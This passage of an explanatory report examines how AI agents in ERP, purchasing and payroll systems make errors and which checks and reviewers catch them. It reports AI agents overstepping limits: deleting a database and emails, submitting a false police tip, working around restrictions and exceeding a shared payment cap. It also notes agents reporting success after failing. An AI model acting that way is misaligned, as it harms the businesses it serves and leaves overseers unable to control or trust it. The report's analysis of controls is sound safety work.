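Pay depends heavily on retroactive changes, because managers often record a promotion or overtime after payday. Each late change that Phoenix could not process went to an adviser, and the advisers soon fell behind. Some employees received too little pay or none, and others received too much. Wrong pay also led to wrong tax forms and pension deductions.

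Employees noticed the errors quickly because they could compare their pay with what they expected. Fixing them took far longer. Canada's Auditor General reported that about 150,000 employees were waiting for corrections in June 2017, more than a year after the launch, and that unresolved errors came to over C$520 million.

Corrections could make things worse when several changes affected the same person. For example, an employee might be promoted in March and work overtime in April, but the promotion might not reach the pay centre until June. An adviser who then corrects only the salary leaves the overtime at the old hourly rate. If the next adviser uses this half-corrected pay file, the new calculation is wrong too.

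If the government discovered an overpayment after the end of the tax year, the employee had to repay the full pre-tax amount, including money that had gone straight to the tax office. Parliament changed this rule in 2019.

The government had expected Phoenix to save about C$70 million a year. In 2018 a Senate committee reported that it could instead require up to C$2.2 billion in unplanned spending by 2023. The Auditor General blamed failures of project management and oversight.

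### AI agents in live systems

Documented incidents with AI agents mostly involve deleted files, emails and databases. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes several. At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, a coding agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds while the founder watched, unable to stop it. The agent later quoted the rule it had broken, which prohibited destructive commands.

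Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent to ask before doing anything to her emails. The agent had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so much larger that it lost the instruction and started deleting emails. She had to switch off her computer to stop it.

An agent's responsibility for a failure isn't always clear. The Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent disrupted a cost-tracking service at Amazon's cloud business for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon said the cause was a user role with the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing commands.

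People notice quickly when a database or inbox disappears, as in these cases, but a wrong invoice that looks plausible can sit in the ledger for months. An incident at Anthropic is closer to the wrong invoice.

In July 2026 a small Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The site accepted the form, but the recipient marked the tip as spam, which seems to have stopped it from going further. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune and The Business Times reported.

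Anthropic disclosed this case in October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

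The recipient in Philadelphia had reason to judge whether the tip was genuine, while the model had no sign that anything was wrong. A company that relies on its own agent's logs may likewise learn of a false order only when the supplier calls.

OpenAI has disclosed incidents of its own. In *Why AI agents go rogue*, Alexis (2026) asked experts what these disclosures mean for finance chiefs. The experts warned that an agent that meets an obstacle can keep looking for ways to finish its task, even by bypassing a restriction. The danger is greater when instructions are vague or the agent has no safe way to stop. In an ERP system, the obstacle might be a blocked supplier or a missing approval.

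Few documented incidents involve finance, purchasing or payroll. None of ICAEW's examples is a wrong posting, supplier payment or payslip, although accountants are its main readers. The closest is a trial of AI order-taking at McDonald's drive-throughs, which produced orders for bacon-topped ice cream and hundreds of chicken nuggets. Customers could spot those mistakes at once. An agent at Edgefield Group came close to causing a financial error when it recommended refunding legitimate payments, but it could not send the money.

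This doesn't mean such errors are rare. A company that finds a wrong posting can reverse it, and usually has no duty to tell outsiders unless the amount is material, meaning large enough to affect decisions based on the accounts. It may not know that an agent was responsible, because the records may list only the employee who approved the entry. Errors are harder to keep private when outsiders have the money, as with some of Citigroup's mistaken payments.

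Companies also have legal reasons to keep quiet. In Birmingham, the auditor put its findings about the suppliers in a separate report, which the council can withhold because it is legally privileged. A company in a dispute with the maker of its agent might withhold findings in the same way.

### How far the older cases apply to agents

The losses in the older cases are a poor guide to what an agent's errors will cost. All four organisations were introducing new software, and most were also reorganising work, training staff or opening new sites. Nobody can separate the cost of the wrong data from the cost of handling these changes badly. These are also among the worst cases. According to Local Government Lawyer, government commissioners called Birmingham's project the "poorest" ERP launch they had seen. A company adding one agent to a system that has worked for ten years starts from a much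 better position.

Some of the management problems may return with agents, though. ICAEW cites a survey by Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring software, in which 64% of business leaders and engineers said their organisations had deployed agents before feeling fully prepared. Monte Carlo benefits from such worries, but the finding resembles what happened at Target and Birmingham, which put the launch date ahead of the checks.

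The way these errors spread applies more directly to agents, because it doesn't depend on who made them. Target's warehouse program would have rejected the toothbrushes whether an assistant or an agent had entered ten boxes of 100, and Nike's factories would have made the wrong shoes either way. But Target's assistants made many different mistakes, while an agent that misreads a supplier's format may repeat one mistake across thousands of products. A repeated mistake can do more damage, but it's easier to correct once someone recognises the pattern.

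Agents could also have helped with some of the repairs. Checking 120,000 values against suppliers' documents is slow work for a buyer, and an agent could do much of it overnight. But the suppliers' own information was often unreliable, and an agent that compared SAP only with their documents would have accepted those errors as correct.

People noticed most of the errors at Target and Phoenix because something outside the database contradicted it, such as a box that didn't fit or a salary that didn't arrive. This suggests that companies should compare records with things the ERP software did not produce, including counts, bank statements and messages from suppliers. However, errors by agents that do accounting work will probably be harder to detect than these older cases suggest. If an agent wrongly charges a machine overhaul to repairs, no customer, employee or supplier has a reason to complain.

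When a check is missing, the corrections pile up too. Birmingham had to hire people to work through its errors while the same system kept producing new ones, and Phoenix's advisers faced new pay requests every two weeks. An agent that works faster than its reviewers could create such a backlog within days. A company could stop the agent to prevent new errors, whereas Birmingham couldn't stop its only finance system. But if the company has already reassigned the clerks who used to do the work, invoices may go unpaid.

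Even when people noticed an error, organisations did not always act on it. In February 2013, a month before the first stores opened, two people at a Target meeting warned about the supply problems, but nobody proposed a delay. One participant later said that "nobody wanted to be the one to say" it was a disaster. Managers at the British Post Office trusted the Horizon accounting software over the branch operators who disputed its figures.

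Agents can't be relied on to report their own failures, even though they have no careers to protect. In tests, they often reported success after failing. The managers who choose an agent may also have promised savings from it, as Birmingham's managers did with Oracle. A clerk who finds the agent's mistakes therefore needs a way to report them to someone whose results don't depend on the project.

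## Which automated checks stop an agent's error?

An automated check compares an entry with something else the software holds, such as a format, a budget or another document. It can catch an error only if the error makes the two conflict. If an agent orders gloves at €36 a pair instead of €3, the supplier's invoice will eventually show a different price from the order. But a check has no mismatch to detect when an agent charges a €60,000 machine overhaul to repairs, because every record in the ERP system shows the same wrong account.

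### Fields, formats and links

When an agent saves a record, the software checks that each required field has a value in the right form, such as a date or a number. It also checks links to other records, such as whether an account is on the company's list. These checks run before a mistake can spread to other records.

The glove order and the overhaul both pass, because €36 is a valid price and "repairs" is a real account. A link check also accepts the wrong supplier when two have similar names, because both exist. Making more fields compulsory doesn't always help, because an agent that lacks the information may enter a plausible guess, which is harder to find later than a blank.

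Companies can add rules about plausible values. If the software rejected any price more than three times the last one paid, it would stop the glove order before the supplier received it. A similar rule could send every repair above €10,000 to an accountant, which would catch the overhaul. But someone has to anticipate a mistake to write a rule for it, and standard software can't identify repairs that are really improvements.

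### Spending limits and budgets

A spending limit compares the amount of a request or an order with the most an account may commit. Suppose an agent may place orders of up to €5,000 by itself. The correct glove order, for €1,440, would go straight to the supplier, while the wrong one, for €17,280, would go to a manager first. This is partly luck, because an order with too low a price would have stayed under the limit. The €60,000 overhaul also goes to a manager, but only because of its amount, which is correct.

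A limit on each transaction doesn't control the total. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a customer service department in which five agents could each compensate a customer up to their own limit. Company policy also capped the customer's total at $40 a quarter. The agents could look up earlier payments, yet they exceeded the shared cap in 47 of 60 runs, including at least one run with each of the ten models. They paid more and checked the payment history less often when under stronger pressure to meet performance targets. After an automated repair of the workflow's controls, the total stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs, although these used only one model. Buying agents that share a budget could overspend in the same way if the software checks only their individual orders.

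A budget check looks at totals. Microsoft's *Budget control overview* describes how Dynamics 365 Finance, its ERP product for larger companies, compares a purchase with the money still available to a department, an account or a combination of the two. The check can run on purchase requests, orders or journal entries. The company decides which documents and accounts to include, whether drafts count against the budget and who may exceed it. It can also set the check to warn users but let them continue. In one of Microsoft's examples, the company leaves out the freight account, so the software doesn't check freight on purchase orders.

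The overhaul error is closest to being caught here. If the repairs budget has €40,000 left, the software may report that the purchase exceeds it by €20,000. But the message is about the amount, not the account, and a manager who knows the machine needed the work may approve the overrun. If next year's budget is based on this year's spending, the next overhaul will fit within it and trigger no message.

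### Order, receipt and invoice

The three-way match runs when the invoice arrives. According to Microsoft's *Set up Accounts payable invoice matching validation*, this check compares the unit price on the invoice with the price on the order, and the quantity on the invoice with the quantity received. A two-way match compares only the prices. Companies can require different matches for different suppliers and products, or no match at all.

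The match should catch the glove error, because the supplier's invoice comes from outside the company and contains the real price. How the error appears depends on the unit the supplier uses:

| Invoice line | Price comparison | Quantity comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 480 pairs at €3 | €3 on the invoice, €36 on the order | 480 on the invoice, 480 received |
| 40 boxes at €36 | €36 on the invoice, €36 on the order | 40 on the invoice, 480 received |

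If the supplier bills in boxes and the software ignores the unit, the prices match and the invoice looks like a bill for the first 40 pairs, with 440 still to come. Companies that often receive partial invoices have a reason to ignore such shortfalls, and SAP's *Setting Tolerances* explains how to turn off the check that flags them.

In both versions the invoice is for less than the order, and some products check this less strictly because companies worry more about paying too much. Microsoft's software allows prices below the order by default. SAP's *Entering Invoices with Variances* explains that an invoice below the lower limit produces a message, but the user can still post it and the software does not block payment. Infor's *Setting up Tolerances for Purchase Invoice Matching*, by contrast, gives an example in which an order for 100 matches neither an invoice for 80 nor one for 120.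 To catch errors like the glove price, a company needs a match that also flags invoices below the order.

Systems also differ in how they handle a mismatch. When an invoice exceeds an upper limit, SAP lets the user post it but blocks the whole invoice for payment until someone releases it, so the ledger already contains the entry although the money hasn't left. Sage Intacct's *Match tolerances overview* describes a stricter design, which posts an entry only if it is within the tolerance and otherwise leaves it for the purchasing manager to correct or override. In Microsoft's product, a company can require approval before posting or choose "Allow with warning". A warning may do little to stop an agent. In the ERP-Bench trial where GPT-5.5 detected an unexpected price, it confirmed the order anyway.

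Posting the invoice sometimes corrects the accounts. Suppose the supplier bills 480 pairs at €3 a pair after the company has sold 300 of them, and the company values its stock at average cost. Under SAP's rules, the software would divide the €15,840 price difference according to how many pairs are still in stock, taking €5,940 off the stock value and posting the other €9,900 to an account for price differences. These corrections are right, but they aren't made until the invoice is posted, and the sales manager may have raised the price of the gloves by then.

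The overhaul passes the match because its documents all agree.

### Percentage and absolute tolerances

Few companies want to investigate every cent, so they set a tolerance, the difference that a match accepts without asking a person. A percentage tolerance and an absolute one can treat the same error differently:

| Correct amount | Amount entered | Error | 5% tolerance | €50 tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
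| €200 | €240 | €40 (20%) | Flags it | Accepts it |
| €10,000 | €10,040 | €40 (0.4%) | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| €10,000 | €10,400 | €400 (4%) | Accepts it | Flags it |

A percentage tolerance allows larger discrepancies on larger invoices. An absolute tolerance allows the same amount on every invoice, which may be a fifth of a small bill. Companies can apply both, and SAP blocks an invoice if the discrepancy exceeds either upper limit.

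Errors below both limits can still add up. Suppose a supplier bills each €1,000 order as €1,045 less an agreed discount of €45, and an agent keeps entering the amount before the discount. Each error is €45, or 4.5%, which is within both tolerances in the table. After 2,000 invoices, the company has overpaid €90,000.

A running total helps when the errors belong to one order. Microsoft's software can compare the total billed so far for an order line with the line's value. If the company receives a €10,000 order in ten parts and the agent enters €1,045 for each, the total doesn't pass €10,000 until the tenth invoice brings it to €10,450. A €50 tolerance on the total would then flag it, while a 5% tolerance would accept anything up to €10,500. A running total doesn't help if the 2,000 invoices belong to 2,000 separate orders.

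Software can also write off a small difference automatically. SAP's *Posting Small Differences* gives the example of a material ordered at $10.87 but invoiced at $10.78 because of a typing error. If the user enters the invoice total without changing the item, the software posts the missing nine cents to an account for small differences, so that debits equal credits. This costs less than an investigation. But a company that uses an agent should watch this account. Random errors mostly cancel out, so a balance that keeps growing in one direction suggests a repeated mistake.

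### Duplicate invoices

A duplicate check compares a new invoice with earlier ones to stop the company from paying twice. SAP says the check in one of its products can compare the supplier, currency, company, gross amount, invoice date and reference (usually the supplier's invoice number). The check runs when someone enters the invoice. It doesn't help with the gloves or the overhaul, since each has only one invoice.

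The duplicate-invoice check depends heavily on the invoice's reference number. If a supplier emails the same PDF twice, and an agent reads the number as 10458 the first time and as 1O458, with a letter O, the second time, the software gives no message because the references differ. SAP's *Check for Duplication of Invoice Entry* says a company can leave the reference out of the comparison, which makes the check more likely to find duplicates. But the check would then also flag separate invoices that look alike, such as the two for the same amount on the same day that Sage's test agent took for duplicates.

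The settings leave other gaps. SAP's *Supplier Invoice Duplication Check* says that in the cloud edition, a company has to switch the check on for each supplier individually. The company also has to set up separate messages for invoices that a program posts in the background, as an agent may well do. Each message can be an error, which stops the posting, or only a warning. SAP's *Invoice Duplicate Check for Different Document Types* adds that the standard check can miss an invoice that someone posts again as a different document type.

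### Segregation of duties when agents work in sequence

Segregation of duties bars any one person or account from carrying out two steps that together would allow an unchecked error or fraud. For instance, an account that creates suppliers may not also pay them. The software compares each account's permissions with a list of forbidden combinations when an administrator grants them or when someone tries to act. The check doesn't examine the entries themselves, so the gloves and the overhaul both pass.

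Segregation of duties protects the other checks. If the agent that enters an invoice can also edit the purchase order, it can clear a mismatch by changing the order to match the invoice. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of how developers build agents, says that companies must enforce approvals and segregation of duties even when an agent could use another tool to get around them.

Separate accounts are not enough when one agent acts on another's behalf. In a further experiment by Ma and colleagues, an agent passed a question to a specialist agent with wider access to company data. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached a person who was not allowed to see it. The specialist could have asked what that person was allowed to see but never did. When the researchers made the software pass on the original requester's permissions with each question, no restricted information got through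 in 20 new runs, and the agents still answered every time. In an ERP system, a purchasing agent that may not change bank details could likewise ask a master data agent to change them, and the software would record the change as permitted because the master data agent's account is allowed to make it.

Information can also change as it moves along a chain. Ma and colleagues gave agents a meeting transcript in which a finance manager personally favoured an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email to the customer misstated whether the company had approved the discount or had even submitted it for approval. The mistake most often began in the customer database's status field, which contains only a word like "reviewed" that a later agent may take to mean "approved".

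Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, describe a longer chain for PwC, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on such controls. Four agents work in four systems:

1. An agent in Salesforce, a sales system, prepares quotes and hands over each closed deal.
2. An agent in Oracle records the revenue.
3. An agent in SAP buys the outside services needed to fulfil the contract.
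4. An agent in Workday updates the salespeople's commission.

Every agent has the right permissions, and none has a forbidden combination of them. After nine months, an internal audit finds 87 deals on which the commission was higher than the profit left after paying for outside services. For example, a €100,000 deal with €93,000 in outside services leaves €7,000, so a 10% commission of €10,000 turns it into a €3,000 loss.

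Acciarri and Sullivan name no company and don't say whether any of this happened, so the scenario is best read as an illustration. They treat it as a failure of segregation of duties and recommend testing the combined actions of all the agents. Such a test would show that nobody reviews the whole chain, but the four steps were already separate, as segregation of duties requires. The company had no check comparing commission with profit after all costs. Four human departments could make the same mistake, though agents would probably repeat it faster.

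### Which errors the checks can catch

The table sets these checks against the types of error that agents make. It assumes that the company has switched each check on.

| Error | Fields and links | Spending limit or budget | Three-way match | Duplicate check | Segregation of duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed entry | Usually | No | No | No | No |
| Wrong price or quantity | Only with a rule on plausible values | If the amount is too high | Usually, if it works in both directions | No | No |
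| Wrong account | No | Only if it overruns a budget | No | No | No |
| Wrong record | If the record doesn't exist | No | If price or quantity then differs | If it enters an invoice twice | No |
| Broken company rule | No | If the rule concerns amounts | No | No | If the rule concerns who may act |
| Omitted step | If a required field is empty | No | If there is no receipt | No | No |
| Wrong recipient | If the recipient doesn't exist | No | No | No | If the recipient lacks permission |
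| False report of success | No | No | No | No | No |

Posting to the wrong account is the hardest ledger error to stop. It is also the error that current models make most often in the crypto accounting test, where they got nearly all the amounts right. The checks are therefore strongest against mistakes that good models rarely make. A false report passes every check because it is a message to the person in charge, not a ledger entry.

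### What a series of checks lets through

A simple formula estimates how many errors survive several checks in a row:

errors remaining = N × e × (1 − d1)(1 − d2)(1 − d3)

Here N is the number of transactions, e is the share with an error, and each d is a check's detection rate, the share of errors reaching the check that it detects. At a 1% error rate, 100,000 transactions contain 1,000 errors. The detection rates below are invented, but the higher set might suit wrong prices and the lower set wrong accounts.

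| Detection rates | After check 1 | After check 2 | After check 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 50%, 30% | 400 | 200 | 140 |
| 5%, 20%, 30% | 950 | 760 | 532 |

Halving the agent's error rate would halve both results, to 70 and 266. A fourth check that caught half the remaining errors would do the same.

The formula goes wrong if a company tests each check separately on the same errors and multiplies the miss rates. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 errors are wrong prices and 400 are wrong accounts. The first check catches 60% of the errors, which are all the wrong prices. The other two catch 50% and 30% of the original errors, but these are all wrong prices too. Run after the first check, they catch nothing more, so 400 errors remain instead of 140. Replacing them with a check that catches only wrong accounts would leave 200 errors, even if it caught just 20% of the original 1,000.

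An AI model that checks another model's work may miss that model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate models or come from the same developer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and hid which model had written each answer. A model was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written it.

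A better agent's errors can also be harder for a checker to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that solved problems with 15 that checked the solutions. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to reject, while strong models reasoned consistently from an early mistake. None of this research involved bookkeeping. A second model can still catch some errors, but it would probably help more if it worked from different evidence, such as the contract or the engineer's report on the machine, instead of rereading the same invoice.

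### Measures designed for agents

Several further measures don't depend on recognising an error. One is narrow permissions, which limit the damage an agent can do. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes giving an agent its own account for a single job, with only the access that job requires. An invoice agent restricted in this way could still post an invoice to the wrong expense account, but it couldn't change a supplier's bank details.

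Holding entries as drafts allows time for the other checks to run and for a person to approve each entry before it reaches the ledger. This works only if other programs ignore drafts. For example, if the overnight planning run counts a draft delivery as stock, the error spreads to the plan while the entry is still a draft.

Another check is a confidence threshold. The agent gives each entry a confidence score, and the company accepts entries above the threshold and sends the rest to a person. How well this works depends on calibration, which is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose an agent gives 8,000 invoices a confidence of 98%. If it is well calibrated, about 160 of them are wrong. If only 90% are right, 800 are wrong, but the scores are the same. To tell which case applies, someone has to check a random sample against evidence from outside the ledger.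 A sample of 200 would contain about four errors in the first case and 20 in the second.

An agent can be well calibrated on average and still be unreliable on the entries that matter. For example, suppose an agent assigns 95% confidence to each of 950 phone bills and 50 machine overhauls. If it gets 98% of the phone bills and 40% of the overhauls right, its overall accuracy is 95.1%, which almost exactly matches its confidence. Yet 30 of the 50 overhauls go through with an error. Companies should therefore test calibration separately for each kind of transaction, and large or unusual ones may need a rule that applies regardless of the confidence score.

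An agent can also be highly confident because it is repeating an earlier mistake. If it finds ten earlier overhauls wrongly recorded in the repairs account, it has good reason to be confident that the next one belongs there, but it is still wrong. A second model may not catch the error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI that grade work against written criteria, and the language models repeated nearly all the errors that the other kind made with high confidence.

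Volume limits reduce the damage an error does before anyone discovers it. If an agent posts 5,000 entries a day, 2% of them are wrong and someone notices after two days, the company has 200 entries to correct. With a limit of 500 a day, it has 20. The limit also delays correct entries.

An agent's freedom to act can also depend on whether someone can undo the action. AWS recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility into those an agent may take alone, those it must report and those that need approval. In purchasing, a company might let the agent create drafts alone but require it to report ledger postings and get approval before sending a payment. AWS warns that treating every action alike either slows routine work or lets serious actions through. It also recommends a fallback for when no reviewer is available, because the agent may otherwise wait forever. An action that looks reversible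 may still start a workflow that isn't, as when the equipment assignment in ServiceNow lowered an employee's clearance.

### Repairs that hide errors

Some software corrects an agent's invalid decision instead of rejecting it. This keeps work moving but can make an unreliable agent look reliable. *ERPBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, September 2026) recorded such corrections in a simulated cereal manufacturer. It is unrelated to ERP-Bench, the set of Odoo tasks.

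In each of six rounds, an agent set prices, production, purchases, marketing and finances for the next 30 days. The simulation checked whether the company could carry out these decisions, skipped or adjusted those it couldn't, and continued. The score was the company's estimated value after the last round. Six models each played 100 scenarios twice, once against rivals that followed fixed rules and once against each other, for a total of 1,200 runs.

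| Logged event | Number |
|---|---|
| Skipped production that the factory had no capacity or materials for | 3,761 |
| Requested an investment that was not available | 355 |
| Replaced missing or malformed output with a default decision | 275 |
| Changed a production quantity to fit the allowed range | 118 |
| Recovered from a program crash | 48 |

None of these events appears in the final valuation. The simulation may replace some of an agent's decisions with safe defaults, which can give it the same good score as an agent whose decisions all worked. The two would perform differently in a real company, where the software may not have such defaults.

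Zhang and colleagues warn against combining the events into an error rate, because they can overlap and don't all mean the same thing. Skipped production often reflects an ambitious plan in a small factory, while default decisions and crashes are stronger signs of an unreliable agent. When the models competed with each other, those with fewer interventions tended to build more valuable companies, but six models are too few to establish a pattern. The results also don't show how much the repairs raised any model's score.

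ERP systems make similar repairs when they fill a blank category with a default or post nine cents to an account for small differences. A company that judges its agent by the number of finished invoices will miss these repairs, so it should log each type separately and look for changes over time. *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close* (Fulmore, 2026) recommends deciding before launch which match rates, exceptions and error rates are normal, and at what point to withdraw the agent. Exceptions may fall because the agent is making fewer mistakes or because someone has widened a tolerance.

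## Do reviewers catch what the automated checks let through?

When an automated check finds a mismatch, it usually sends the transaction to a person. Many companies also have someone approve entries that passed every check, such as the agent's entry charging a €60,000 overhaul to repairs. These reviewers may have information that the software lacks, but they need the right documents and enough time to read them.

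### What an approver sees

An approver usually sees a summary of the transaction and a button to approve it. For the overhaul, the screen might show the supplier's name, €60,000, the repairs account and a note that the invoice matches its order. Only the account is wrong, and "repairs" looks reasonable for work on a machine. To find the mistake, the approver would have to open the engineer's report, see that the work will keep the machine running for five more years, and know that the company records such work as an asset.

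Other errors look just as normal in a summary:

| Error | What the summary shows | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gloves ordered at €36 a pair | 480 pairs, €17,280 | The supplier's price list, which gives €36 for a box of 12 |
| Invoice entered under a supplier with a similar name | A familiar name and the right amount | The tax number on the PDF |
| Parts recorded as received too early | "Received in full" | The delivery note or the shelf |
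| Order reported as sent but still a draft | The agent's message that the order has gone out | The order's status in the ERP system |

The agent that makes the entry often also writes the summary the approver reads. If the agent misread the invoice, the same error appears in both, so comparing them won't reveal it.

### Two payments at Citigroup

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Its loan software could not easily handle the transaction, so staff entered it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They then had to redirect the principal to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank.

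The trial court found that, to hold back the principal, staff had to enter the internal account in three fields, Principal, Front and Fund, but they filled in only Principal. One employee of a contractor in India entered the payment, a second checked it, and a senior manager at Citibank in the US approved it. All three believed the one field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount, and the interest was supposed to leave.

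Citibank mistakenly sent Revlon's lenders about $894 million of its own money, discovered the error the next day and asked for it back. According to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), managers representing about 200 lenders returned some $385 million, but ten managers kept about $500 million. Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so those ten had received far more than they could have sold it for. They argued that Citibank had paid exactly what Revlon owed, and that they had no reason to suspect such an error from a sophisticated bank.

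A trial judge agreed with them in February 2021. The Second Circuit appeals court overturned that judgment in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), more than two years after the payment. Lincoln Daily News reports that the court was unanimous and ruled this way partly because the debt wasn't due for another three years.

Citibank's three approvals protected it little better than one would have, because all three people had the same wrong belief about the software. Showing the total about to leave the bank next to the expected $7.8 million would probably have helped more than a fourth approver, because a reviewer could notice the difference without understanding the software's three fields.

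Reviewers can miss even an obviously wrong amount. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025) reports that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee caught it an hour and a half after the bank had processed it. According to Fortune (2025), that employee had noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, so the discovery didn't come from another review of the same entry.

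Citigroup reversed the mistaken $81 trillion credit several hours later, and no money left the bank. It told Entrepreneur that so large a payment would not have gone through anyway (*Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*). *Bank error in your favor* (Lang, 2025) reports that the bank had ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year. These cases show that review by several people can fail, but not how often it does, because a bank has no reason to publicise the errors its reviewers catch.

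### Reading an entry compared with typing it again

Experiments can measure how often checkers fail, because the researchers know where the errors are. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three ways of entering data from 30 sheets. One group typed each sheet once, another did the same and then compared the screen with the sheet by eye, and the third typed everything twice and resolved the differences.

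Checking typed data by eye left about 31 times as many errors as typing the data twice, and was not significantly better than typing it once with no check. The errors gave 66% of the people who checked by eye a wrong value for a common statistic on how consistent a questionnaire is.

The gap may be smaller at work. In the medical studies pooled by Garza and colleagues, forms typed by two people had about half as many errors as forms typed by one. Those studies covered many teams and systems, so they don't isolate the effect of typing twice as well as a randomised experiment would. But Barchard and Pace tested students, who may have been less careful than people whose jobs depend on the data.

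*Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* tested data checking separately from data entry. The researchers entered 20 data sheets, planted errors in them, and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct the errors. Some students compared the data by eye, some read it aloud alone or with a partner, and some retyped everything. Retyping was by far the most accurate method, but it was slower than reading aloud alone.

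The students who typed again still made some errors, always in the same way. When their two versions differed, they made them match each other without checking them against the original sheet, and sometimes introduced a new error. A clerk can do the same with an invoice that doesn't match its order, by changing one of the two figures until the error message disappears. The researchers suggest giving the mismatches to someone else.

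In all these experiments, the checker had a sheet showing the right answer. The overhaul invoice doesn't contain the right account, so comparing the entry with the invoice by eye is probably an even weaker check than it was in the experiments. Having a second clerk retype the invoice would also fail if that clerk copied the account from the order.

### Automation bias

A reviewer of an agent's work also sees the agent's answer before forming their own. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated answer and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes two results of this bias. People follow wrong advice, as when an approver accepts an agent's incorrect choice of the repairs account. They also overlook problems that the system did not flag, as when nobody opens an invoice because it has no warning.

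The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Correction also takes extra work on many approval screens, where accepting an entry takes one click but rejecting it may mean writing a reason, finding the right account and answering questions from a supplier who is waiting to be paid.

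AI errors can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their own estimate across a 25% threshold to the same side as the AI's. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these wrong changes more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

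The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including some where the AI was right, so it is not the share of wrong advice that the experts accepted. It may also be too low for accounting work, because the experts committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's, while an approver sees the agent's choice of account from the start.

### Rare errors

As an agent improves, its reviewers find fewer mistakes, and people who rarely find anything tend to look less carefully. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched for tools in cluttered images similar to X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

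Searching a picture is different from judging an invoice, so the exact rates may not apply here. But a reviewer who has approved 300 correct invoices in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too.

AI reviewers can also check less when they expect few errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one AI model check short briefs that another had drafted from company filings. Each brief contained nine figures, and every check had a stated cost. When Lijo told the reviewer the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told a tenth of that rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

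The reviewer followed its instructions sensibly, since the checks would not have been worthwhile with so few errors. A company can cause the same failure by telling staff who review machine overhauls that an agent is 99% accurate, when that figure was measured on phone bills.

### What the workload does to review

Suppose a company receives 2,000 invoices a day, its automated checks send 20% of them to reviewers, and each review takes three minutes. Reviewing those 400 invoices takes 20 hours, which is two and a half people working eight hours each on nothing else. If volume doubles and the company hires no one, reviewers have a minute and a half for each review.

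Halving the time can more than double the missed errors. Lijo uses a simple formula from search theory, which assumes that each further minute of looking is equally likely to reveal an error that is still there:

share of errors found = 1 − e^(−t/m)

Here t is the time spent on an item and m is the average time it takes to find an error, both in minutes. The table uses m = 5 and assumes that 5% of the invoices under review are wrong.

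| | Normal day | Double volume, same staff |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices sent for review | 400 | 800 |
| Time per invoice | 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Wrong invoices among them | 20 | 40 |
| Errors found | 9 | 10 |
| Errors missed | 11 | 30 |

The staff look at twice as many invoices but find only one more error, and the number they miss nearly triples. If they still spend three minutes on each invoice, they fall behind by 400 a day, and 2,000 are waiting after five working days. Suppliers then get their money late, and managers have a reason to widen the tolerances so that fewer invoices need review.

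The error rate and the five minutes are invented. The formula also overstates what reviewers can catch, because it assumes that anyone who looks long enough will find the error. A reviewer can't find the overhaul mistake if the screen doesn't link to the engineer's report.

A court in Los Angeles has such a workload. When someone sues over a debt and the debtor doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor after checking the paperwork. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average 55 pages. The court receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year.

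The researchers asked trained law students to review 188 cases that the court had approved. The students found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, 10% asked for too much money, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. They took 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, reviewing 30,000 cases would take about 7,000 hours a year instead of 2,000. The sample contains no rejected cases, so it can't show what share of all errors the attorneys caught.

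A better agent reduces this workload, but it may not reduce the errors that get through. Lijo also calculates the error rate at which checking stops being worthwhile:

break-even error rate = m / (c − r)

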